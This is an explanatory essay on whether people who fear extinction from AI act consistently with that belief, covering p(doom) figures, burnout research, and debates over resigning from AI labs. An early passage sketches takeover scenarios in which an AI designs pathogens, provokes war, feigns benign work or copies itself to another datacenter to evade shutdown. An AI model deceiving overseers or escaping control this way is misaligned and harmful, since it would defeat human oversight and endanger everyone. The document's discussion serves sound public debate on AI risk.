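# How Much Action on AI Existential Risk Is Enough, and Whether Those Who Fear It Act Accordingly

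## The people, their claims and the charge of inconsistency

Some researchers, engineers, writers and donors believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may kill everyone within years or decades. Most of them respond with fairly ordinary work, such as running experiments, publishing essays, drafting policy proposals and giving money, and otherwise live much as their neighbours do. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, a report for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, observed that the urgency of AI safety advocates exceeds their openness to drastic measures. Pho wrote the report on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, a leading AI company.

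Critics draw harsher conclusions from the same gap. Some infer that the advocates do not mean what they say, and others that they mean it but fail to live up to it. Both inferences depend on exactly what the advocates claim, which varies a good deal.

### What the advocates claim

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. This report concerns the existential risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or humanity intend. People who fear superintelligence worry that it will arrive before anyone knows how to align it.

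Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, put the argument starkly to a general audience in a 2023 article for TIME. He wrote that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that didn't care would treat human bodies as material for other uses. He argued that humanity would lose a conflict with it about as surely as the eleventh century would lose a war with the twenty-first. Engineers normally learn from failures, but in his view nobody would survive the first serious failure here to learn from it. He concluded that if anyone builds superhuman AI under roughly present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.

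In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke lists the ways believers usually imagine this happening. He ranks an engineered pathogen as the most plausible, followed by a nuclear war that an AI provokes, with hijacked robots and self-replicating nanomachines further down. He doesn't think someone could simply switch the AI off, because a system able to design a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer or copy itself to another datacenter.

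A person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called p(doom), a term that probably first appeared in a 2009 comment on the internet forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky's is above 95%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun has said less than 0.01%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said 25% in September 2025. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known bloggers in these circles, has given figures between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's long sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median probability given for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%.

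These figures do not all measure the same thing. Some cover a century and others a decade, some assume that superintelligence gets built, and "doom" can include outcomes that people survive. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover.

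Timelines are a person's estimates of when AI of a given power will exist. They bear directly on conduct, because a 20% chance of catastrophe spread over a century and a 20% chance by next Christmas call for different lives. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that on the current path an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory would appear some time in 2027. Such a system could then improve itself, and the group wrote that this would leave humanity in "a very bad position". The forecast was the occasion for one of the clearest recent statements of the inconsistency charge, by Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

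### From a forum subject to a public cause

Two overlapping communities supplied most of the early believers. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong that studies clear reasoning and has discussed AI risk since the 2000s. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and it funds much AI safety work. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introduction, describes EA as both a research field and a practical movement, and starts from the observation that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. Comparing causes in this way can easily lead someone to focus on extinction risk, because extinction would affect everyone.

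The institutions are older than the current AI industry. MIRI was founded in 2000 under an earlier name, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing a group blog on human rationality in 2006, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, which grew out of that blog. The forum's declared subject is better reasoning, but its staff write on the welcome page that they run the site mainly because they want the arrival of powerful AI to go well.

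LessWrong also brought people into the younger effective altruism (EA) movement. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of EA through the forum. By 2020 the share had fallen to 8.2%, as EA found other ways to recruit. But only about a fifth of the LessWrong users who answered a 2016 survey called themselves effective altruists.

Money followed. By June 2022 three funders with close ties to these communities had given LessWrong and the nonprofit that runs it more than $5 million between them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the most, over $2.3 million; the Future Fund gave $2 million and Open Philanthropy $760,000. Such donors also paid for research groups, and a topic that people had once argued about in their spare time became a field in which they could hold jobs. (How forum norms and funders steer what members do is a large subject in itself.)

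The idea reached the wider public in 2023. In March, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought it asked for too little, and wrote the TIME article instead. On 30 May, hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some newspapers suspected the executives of seeking publicity, or rules that would suit their own companies, and that suspicion has persisted.

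MIRI, which had focused on technical research for most of its history, turned to governance and public persuasion at about this time. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* reported Soares's warning that time to stop a superhuman AI is running out. Other groups paid to reach a larger audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator had drawn 1.6 million.

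AI existential risk drew mass attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC and the Guardian among the outlets that reported Hubinger's remark. The television journalist Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon, and the AI critic Gary Marcus responded with a rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus called end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and a distraction from harms that AI already causes, but still valued Coxon's testimony about what people inside the companies think.

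By then the advocates were hard to describe as one camp. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) described the dispute as having many more than two sides and gave listeners a guide to the factions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* compares AI safety unfavourably with climate activism, whose factions at least agree that warming must slow and reverse. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a planned datacenter and researchers who write about superintelligence have no such shared aim.

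### The charge, premise by premise

After Coxon's resignation, Goedecke found, many people could not believe that AI researchers hold such views. Some took the warnings for a publicity campaign. Others reasoned that a person who really believed them would be "bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". Stripped of its colour, that second reaction is an argument:

1. These people say that AI may soon kill everyone.
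2. Anyone who believed that would act drastically.
3. They do not act drastically.
4. So they do not believe it, or they are failing morally.

The second premise can be read as a psychological prediction about how frightened people behave, which makes calm behaviour evidence of disbelief. It can also be read as an ethical claim about what the belief would oblige someone to do, in which case calm behaviour is a fault. Each reading supports a different half of the conclusion, and a critic can hold either without the other.

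How drastic a response the second premise can require also depends on how strongly one states the first. Wennerberg writes that at a 10 to 50% chance of human extinction next year, most people would be out of their minds. The two researchers quoted in the same essay make less extreme claims. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers ten years. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave about 20% for the coming year, but for a broader outcome in which misaligned AI stops people from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement, or the side effects of wars and released bioweapons. Both estimates are alarming, but they are smaller or vaguer than the one in the thought experiment.

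Critics who say the advocates do not believe their own warnings often attribute a commercial motive to them. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising their work as supremely important and worthy of enormous investment. Goedecke answers the charge by pointing out that Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, long before anyone had a chatbot to sell, and that believers have spent two decades explaining what they think and why. This is a strong defence of the older rationalists, but a weaker one of an executive who took up the theme once there was a company to finance.

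Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere, but argues that their community prizes measured thought and has taught them to suppress the terror that would make them credible. As a result, they discuss the end of the world in the tone of a technical memo. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the puzzle at the scale of a movement: if AI is so dangerous, why are millions of people not protesting in the streets?

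The public shows a similar gap. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles points out that in the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Answering a survey question takes little effort, so the result is weak evidence of conviction. But anyone who applies the second premise to safety researchers has to explain why it should not also apply to about half of American adults.

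What counts as drastic is itself in dispute. The actions at issue include writing, technical and policy research, donating, lobbying, lawful protest, civil disobedience and resignation from a well-paid job. Critics sometimes add private choices, such as saving for a pension or having children. The main positions in the debate part ways over the second and third premises:

| Position | Premise its holders deny | What they hold instead |
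|---|---|---|
| Steady, ordinary work | 2 | A grave risk calls for useful action, and useful action is seldom dramatic |
| Staying in an AI company | 2 | Others would build the technology anyway, so careful people should be among the builders |
| Leaving an AI company | 3, in their own case | Giving up the job is the drastic step, and colleagues should consider it |
| Open campaigning for a halt | 2, in part | Governments must take the drastic step, through law and treaty |
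| Disruptive protest | 3, in their own case | The second premise is true, and most other believers are failing it |

This table omits sceptics such as Pinker and Marcus because they dispute the belief itself. Whether a belief is true is a separate question from whether the people who hold it are sincere and act on it consistently.

### Three senses of "enough"

Much of the argument mixes questions that have separate answers. One is how much income, career, legal safety or family life an individual is obliged to give up for a small change in a very large risk. A junior researcher with two children and a retired millionaire could have the same p(doom) and owe quite different things.

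Another question is what a community should do in total, including the mix of activities as well as the amount. Each rationalist and effective altruist might be doing all that anyone could ask, and together they could still have too many people writing research papers and too few talking to voters. The Effective Altruism Forum essay makes a similar complaint. Its author thinks policy work inside current political limits cannot succeed by itself, and wants the movement to make a pause politically thinkable. That complaint could be right even if no individual researcher has behaved badly.

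The largest question is what a society should spend or forgo. In TIME, Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, a ceiling, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, the tracking of every specialised chip sold, and a readiness to destroy a rogue datacenter by air strike. Only states could do these things, and Yudkowsky later added that the call was for lawful force, as distinct from private violence. Someone can therefore think that governments should go to extraordinary lengths and still have no duty, as a private citizen, to do anything more unusual than advocate honestly. People who make the charge of inconsistency often treat a demand on governments as a personal duty of everyone who supports it.

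## The view that steady, ordinary work is enough

A person can expect AI to kill everyone and still keep regular hours, see friends and sleep eight hours a night. People who defend living this way argue that useful work on a hard problem mostly looks like any other skilled job. Some of them campaign to halt development of the most capable AI models and still tell their volunteers to relax.

### What sort of emergency

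The LessWrong essay *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* discusses when it makes sense to put parts of normal life on hold because of AI, as some people have done. It argues that the longer an emergency lasts, the closer life should stay to normal, because skipping sleep, meals or exercise, running up credit card debt and calling in favours from friends all borrow from the future. Staying awake may help someone who has five hours to fix a problem, but someone who has a year will probably achieve more by sleeping normally.

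It also matters how well a person knows what to do. A homeowner who will lose the house without the next mortgage payment knows exactly how extra hours at a dull job will help. Nobody knows as reliably how to make superintelligence safe. The essay's author argues that under such uncertainty, general abilities such as broad knowledge, friendships and the energy to notice new things are more likely to help than whatever a person would give them up for. The argument depends more on this uncertainty than on any view about timelines. The author would not have been surprised if the period of highest risk came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty.

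People also differ in what they do well, and their skills take a long time to build. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, written by a participant in a residency programme in the summer of 2026, argues that mid-career recruits who have spent ten years becoming excellent at law, cybersecurity or journalism have judgement that an eight-week fellowship cannot reproduce. On this reasoning, a security engineer who fears AI should usually keep doing security engineering, perhaps for a different employer.

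### Slow plans and quick gestures

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that organises protests for a halt to AI development, is one of the firmest advocates of a calm pace. In *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, Elmore (2024) complained that people in the field had let their estimates of the danger creep upward unchecked, because anyone who thinks about AI every day easily becomes more frightened. Elmore noticed the same drift after moving into AI safety. A 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe seemed to Elmore more than enough reason to seek a pause, so a campaigner need not believe that doom is certain or close.

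In another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore argued that freaking out does nothing to reduce the risk. Some volunteers join PauseAI US and lose patience when they discover that protests start small and take a lot of cooperation. They would rather hope for a viral tweet or video, which one person can make in days. Elmore thinks the expected value of such attempts (the benefit multiplied by its probability) is quite low. The alternative is a strategy that takes roughly three to six years and brings some benefits along the way. Volunteers have objected that anyone who plans that far ahead isn't taking the problem seriously. Elmore replies that they mistake urgency for seriousness, and that urgency makes them jump from one short project to the next.

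Elmore also suspects that many people repeat "three years" as a mantra, telling themselves they need only hold out that long before they have won or died. Some become so worn out that they begin to see an upside to dying. The post's remedy is to give up the idea that one person must fix everything. Averting the danger will take small contributions from many people, some of whom may not do their part, and someone who did their share would not be at fault if the world ended anyway.

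This is testimony from someone who runs a volunteer group, and Elmore gives no figures on how often quick gestures succeed. A single video can reach people, as ControlAI's paid collaboration with a YouTube creator did, but that video relied on a budget and the creator's existing audience.

Urgency can also damage work inside organisations. The residency participant found that some senior people in AI safety were sharp in a crisis but unreliable about ordinary follow-through. A junior colleague can waste a week unsure what such a manager wants, however important the cause.

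### When the risk seems too small to change a life

Elmore thinks the danger is serious but still recommends a normal life. Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended the same, partly because the danger may be smaller than many readers believe. The writer starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century, which Ord thought could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Because the writer distrusts elaborate long-range forecasts and usually divides their probabilities by at least five, that estimate falls to 2%.

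The post then compares that figure with familiar risks. An American has about a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, 1.5% of dying from an opioid overdose and 14% of dying from cancer. People wear seatbelts and get screened for cancer, but few decide against having children because a child might become addicted to heroin. The author therefore advises readers to be kind to AI safety researchers and to keep paying into a pension.

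One reader replied that the title had led them to expect a different argument, one for keeping one's plans even if the risk is high. The complaint is fair, because dividing by five is a rule of thumb, and the comparison with car crashes fails for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate of over 95% or expects most of the risk in the next few years. Such people can still live normally, but they need an argument like Elmore's to justify it.

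### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post under a title announcing that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He argued that when survival looks that unlikely, doubling the chance takes it "from 0% to 0%", and few people can keep working for that. He suggested that people with almost no hope aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

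He then gave dignity a technical definition, as a quantity measured on humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity. An action that moves the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ therefore scores

log₂[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − log₂[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)].

Some invented numbers show how the scoring works:

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Percentage points gained | Bits of dignity |
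|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50.1% | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, which is a gain of one bit. The same tenth of a percentage point adds almost nothing when the chance is already 50%. Ten doublings of the odds would raise the chance from 0.1% to about 50%. Enough people contributing enough bits could in principle save the world, though Yudkowsky told readers not to get their hopes up.

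The log-odds scale changes how an achievement feels more than what anyone should do. It gives a sense of progress to people whose best efforts would look negligible if measured in probability. But a tenth of a percentage point is worth the same in expected lives saved at any starting point. And because log odds rise whenever the probability rises, two actions available in the same situation rank in the same order on either measure.

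It also explains Yudkowsky's own pacing. A bit adds nearly 17 percentage points to the chance of survival at even odds but only 0.1 at the bottom of the scale, so effort matters most when the outcome is most in doubt. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely. He had knowingly borrowed against his future to do it and had partly burned himself out, but he did not regret it. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard, reasoning that nobody can fight at full strength all the time.

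Much of the post warns against desperate measures. An imaginary questioner argues that, since everyone will die if their clever scheme fails, they may as well act as if it will work. Yudkowsky answers that people never stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, is planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. He adds that such schemes usually do harm and drain resources from people who might otherwise be ready to take advantage of unexpected luck.

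Yudkowsky extends the point to ethics. When the questioner suggests lying to the public about how much hope remains in order to raise money, he replies that the lie would destroy trust without saving anyone. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. He also advises against running through the streets wailing of doom, because onlookers would associate the belief with people who cannot control themselves. But he wants people to speak plainly about the danger, even if some listeners panic.

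Readers left more than 540 comments and disagreed sharply. One said the slogan amounted to giving up, and doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity as for a future worth having. Another found the advice sane and healthy because it freed people from having to believe that their plans would succeed. A third said they had decided to work on alignment after learning how little the experts knew. A fourth wrote that the post's popularity made them feel they were going crazy. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues liked both the post and the angriest reply to it, and told people to adopt whichever attitude worked for them. The post's April Fool's Day date added to the confusion. At the end of the post, the questioner asks whether it is all a joke, and Yudkowsky says "of course" before telling readers to decide by working out what is true.

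He has kept working since 2022, whatever his slogan suggested to readers then, and has put his effort into a political remedy. In 2022 he thought that persuading companies would achieve little, because if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The worldwide moratorium he proposed in TIME in 2023 would bind Facebook too. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book that presented the warning to a general audience.

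### Guilt as a motive

Anyone who thinks the stakes are enormous can easily feel guilty about an evening off. In April 2015, Soares began *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays against that feeling. He called guilt "both unhealthy and inefficient" as a motive and said it was especially common among effective altruists (So8res, 2015). Some people he knew would binge on television, feel terrible, and use that feeling to drive a burst of work the next day. Others worked until they nearly collapsed because they felt guilty whenever they stopped.

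Soares wanted people to keep caring about the world without using guilt as motivation. He asked readers to set aside everything they felt they *should* do and see what they would still put effort into. Someone who drops the obligations and still cares intensely about something larger than themselves has little use for guilt. In notes on Soares's series *Replacing Guilt*, the writer Andy Matuschak picks out a related claim about rest. Soares thinks people should arrange their lives so that moving along at a sustainable pace is itself the restful state, whereas most people think of inactivity as the natural state they return to when their duties are done.

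Soares also told readers to stop matching their mood to the state of the world. He imagines a "grim-o-meter" with at most a dozen settings. Such a gauge might be useful to a film detective searching for one kidnapped child, but it cannot register billions of lives and the whole future of humanity. He advises setting it by one's own circumstances instead. One reader later asked a forum how to do this, after finding that they couldn't do it at will.

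The method can weaken people's motivation, as Soares himself reported. Three people told him that he had broken theirs. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and a third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. He said this was partly the intention, and went on to write about what might replace guilt, which some people had relied on to get their work done.

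Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, conceded in a July 2026 podcast that self-punishment often works as a motive for high achievers. The podcast is from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers. Greenberg borrows the term "dirty fuel" for this motive because it is very hard on people psychologically and may end in burnout. He suggests trying other motives, such as curiosity or the company of collaborators, on small tasks first. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, admitted that her urge to overwork came partly from wanting people to admire her. If that is common, some of what looks like moral seriousness in these communities is competition for status, and easing off would harm the cause less than the guilty person fears.

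### Evidence on burnout and distress

Greenberg's team also surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in the field. 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt, and 54% anxiety or worry. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 52% said their difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

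The survey was small, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. It also grouped people working on AI safety with those working on other causes, and it covered only people who were still working, so it missed those who had already left. Some respondents said the work had helped them, because doing something was easier to bear than passive dread.

It is also unclear how much of this distress comes from thinking about extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used a chatbot to gather comparable figures for young academics, including a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in which 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Another reader objected that academia has low pay and insecure jobs, while AI safety has plenty of money. The commenter replied that much of AI safety runs on fellowships of a few months, after which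 people must apply again. If insecure work is the main cause, longer contracts would reduce the distress more than a calmer philosophy would.

The residency participant saw a well-connected newcomer arrive intending to reorganise their life around AI safety, burn out quickly and go back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout. The newcomer's colleagues, housemates and friends all talked about AI, so the newcomer could not get away from the subject. A senior manager in the field suggested that burnout can be high even among people who don't work especially long hours, because someone who hopes to prevent extinction can always think of a reason to continue.

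Research on climate activists describes the same trap. For *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025) interviewed five people who had stopped or sharply reduced their activism because of stress. All five felt the crisis was so vast that they had no real alternative to acting. Several kept asking why so few others were helping, and concluded that they must do more themselves. The study can show how burnout develops but not how common it is, since it covers only five people, all chosen because they had burned out. Lord and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that burnout affects 50 to 60% of activists.

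The claim that exhausted people leave has weaker support than its defenders might expect. Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, compared 18 young Californians who were still active in climate groups with 17 who had quit. The interviewers asked both groups what had made it hard to stay:

| Obstacle | Still active | Had quit |
|---|---|---|
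| Burnout or overwork | 78% | 53% |
| Competing responsibilities | 61% | 71% |
| Disagreement with the group's strategy | 17% | 53% |
| Lack of community | 17% | 47% |
| Belief that collapse will come whatever activists do | 6% | 35% |
| Conflict between members | 0% | 29% |

Those who stayed mentioned burnout more often than those who left, by 14 people to 9. These numbers are too small to show that exhaustion keeps anyone in a movement, but they don't fit the simple explanation that exhaustion drives people out. Disagreement, loneliness and hopelessness separated the groups more clearly. *Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (2025), based on interviews with 26 current and former members of Extinction Rebellion, likewise lists burnout as only one of three broad influences, alongside social ties and beliefs about whether the activism works.

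Exhaustion and withdrawal are separate, though they tend to occur together. *Burnout among disability activists in England* reports that 134 people who completed a standard burnout questionnaire scored significantly higher on exhaustion than on disengagement. Many activists evidently carry on while tired. Rest may still make them happier and better at their work, but a movement that wants to keep its members also needs a strategy they believe in and company they enjoy.

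### Pacing as an excuse, and the problem of short timelines

Advice to slow down suits people who already do too much, but it is just as welcome to people who do very little. Someone who only posts about extinction can always claim to be conserving energy. A commenter on *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* thought many readers needed to hear something closer to the opposite: that they ask too little of themselves, are less fragile than they suppose, and could do good work without first resolving all their personal problems.

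The essay proposes a test that partly meets this worry. People who have responded well to the danger should show unusually strong long-term capacities by exercising, studying, keeping up friendships and attempting research that might surprise them. People who live on stimulants and say they have no time to read a textbook fail the test, and so does anyone who rests for years without becoming more capable. Greenberg's favourite comparison is similarly demanding. An Olympic athlete takes days off because constant strain causes injuries, but nobody reaches the Olympics by taking days off. The pacing argument concerns how to spread effort over time and leaves open the ethical question of how much effort a person owes.

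Short timelines pose a harder problem, because a five-year plan is worthless if the decisive events happen in two years. A reader asked Elmore whether everyone should give up on the worlds in which AI arrives soonest. Elmore asked in return whether the people who talk about those worlds are working on them, or are panicking and persuading themselves that real work would take too long. If nothing useful can succeed within three years, Elmore said, people should do things that take longer.

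That reply holds if the slow project is valuable enough to outweigh the risk that it will come too late. Suppose a slow project is worth *L* if it has time to mature, a quick one is worth *S*, and *q* is the probability that the decisive events come before the slow project is ready. The slow project is then worth (1 − *q*)*L* on average, so it is the better choice whenever *L* is more than 1/(1 − *q*) times *S*. That means more than twice *S* if *q* is 50%, and more than ten times *S* if *q* is 90%. Elmore rates viral videos so low that the long plan could still be the better choice on fairly short timelines, especially if it yields something in its early years. But a person who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast, in which an AI matches the staff of a laboratory during 2027, would struggle to justify starting a doctorate that ends in 2031.

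That person has good reason to choose a quicker project but little reason to give up sleep, since nobody can work well without it for anything close to a year. Greenberg accepts that fear is useful for short bursts of drastic action, and Yudkowsky deliberately overworked when he thought the outcome could go either way. A believer who expects the next twelve months to settle the matter could reasonably overwork for part of that time, on a project with a clear way to make some difference. None of the burnout studies compares what people achieve in such a sprint with what they achieve at a steady pace, so each person has to decide by judging their own limits.

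## Staying in AI companies or leaving them

People who have decided how hard to work on AI risk must also decide where to work, and many of the relevant jobs are at the companies that build the most capable models. In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed about the danger but made opposite choices about whether to stay at the company.

### Two responses to one belief

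Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon, then 27, was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

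Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Stanciuc described AI company insiders who fear the risk as trapped rather than hypocritical. Each can believe that the risk is real and that stopping alone would hand the lead to whoever worries least. On that view, an employee deciding whether to leave has to consider the size of the risk and also guess what would happen afterward.

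Their jobs differed too. Coxon did capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful, while Hubinger does safety work, which is meant to make it less dangerous. Someone could consistently approve of both decisions, because an engineer who quits a pretraining team may slow the AI race slightly, whereas an alignment researcher who quits may leave a dangerous system less well understood.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon, after nearly two years of doing research and leading an infrastructure team. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the reasons for staying can reinforce themselves. An employee who thinks Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to accept compromises on safety that do this. The same employee has a motive to think badly of OpenAI, because a trustworthy OpenAI would weaken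 the case for racing against it. Zarkesh recognized the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. People who have given up a good job also have a motive to believe that the sacrifice was right.

People can stay at an AI company and still favour slowing down. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argued in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) for "building the brakes", meaning giving humanity the option to halt if the evidence of danger gets stronger. He reasons that safety research takes time, so anyone who rules out slowing down has in effect decided that humanity should die in any scenario where survival requires slowing down.

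Carlsmith is less sure that restraint would work in practice. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can monitor new algorithms, and as algorithms improve, any chips that escape a halt become more dangerous. Governments would also have to decide who may continue alignment research and who approves the next step. He also worries that an international regime might concentrate power, or that a badly designed halt might let authoritarian states get ahead. He still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible.

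### Alexander's case against telling people to quit

In the autumn of 2026 Scott Alexander published *Against SURA* on LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which uses the slang "alignment-pilled" for people and organisations that take the alignment problem seriously. Alexander attributes three demands to supporters of SURA:

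- Alignment-pilled companies must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Alignment-pilled employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their employer is morally better than its competitors.
- Alignment-pilled countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on.

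He adds that supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

Alexander sorts the alternatives into two broad plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause in AI development. Plan C is the fallback if no such pause arrives. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is a critic of Plan C, and his summary in Vitalik (2026), *Contra Scott on SURA*, has four steps:

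1. The alignment-pilled companies race to widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, these companies, or the only one in front, agree to pause.
3. They switch all their effort to making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander thinks Plan A, a global pause, is the better plan but probably won't happen. If so, a large share of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C, and people should avoid wrecking it while they campaign for Plan A. A pause needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology to check that nobody is cheating, while Plan C needs companies whose staff understand the alignment problem and will insist on using their lead to work on it.

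Telling every worried employee to resign would directly weaken the fallback, because the least worried people would be left to decide how to use the lead. Defenders of staying add that if a careful company withdrew, a reckless competitor would have a better chance of winning and could recruit the researchers who still wanted to work at the frontier.

By Alexander's account, SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of the following:

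- Alignment is very unlikely to succeed, at least under the conditions of Plan C.
- Racing to superintelligence under these conditions is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences.
- Racing uses up time that humanity needs.
- Resignations raise awareness and make a pause more likely.

He also thinks SURA lowers the chance of Plan A, and he worries that it has become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists.

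The economics blogger Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side the same week in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026). He argued that companies can afford expensive precautions, such as closer monitoring during training, only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he wrote, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker has less reason than Alexander to fear a race, since he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not influence it.

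### Who has to prove what

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, thinks a person helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He expects people who stay to show that staying helps, whereas Alexander puts the burden of proof on those who urge resignation. Because the evidence on both sides is thin, whichever side has to prove its case will usually fail.

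He concedes that Plan A probably won't happen and that Plan C therefore matters, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He is unsure whether alignment under Plan C is close to hopeless or merely difficult. He agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but doesn't think it follows that each person or group must.

Mowshowitz disagrees mainly about effects at the margin. Plan C might well be finished if every alignment-pilled researcher left, but nobody faces that choice. Coxon could decide only whether one more person left. Mowshowitz admits that the effect of one departure is uncertain, but he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. He also thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect, which can be tested against evidence on past resignations.

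Thinking at the margin suits a person deciding about their own job better than a writer deciding what to recommend to thousands. A post that convinces every alignment researcher at a company has a much larger effect than one person's decision. Alexander was writing about what he took to be a community consensus, so he had some reason to ask what would happen if everyone followed it.

### An illustrative calculation

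A little algebra shows what the two bloggers would have to agree on to agree about resignations. Let *g* be the probability of a global pause, *a* the probability that humanity survives if there is one, and *c* the probability that it survives under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is

*ga* + (1 − *g*)*c*.

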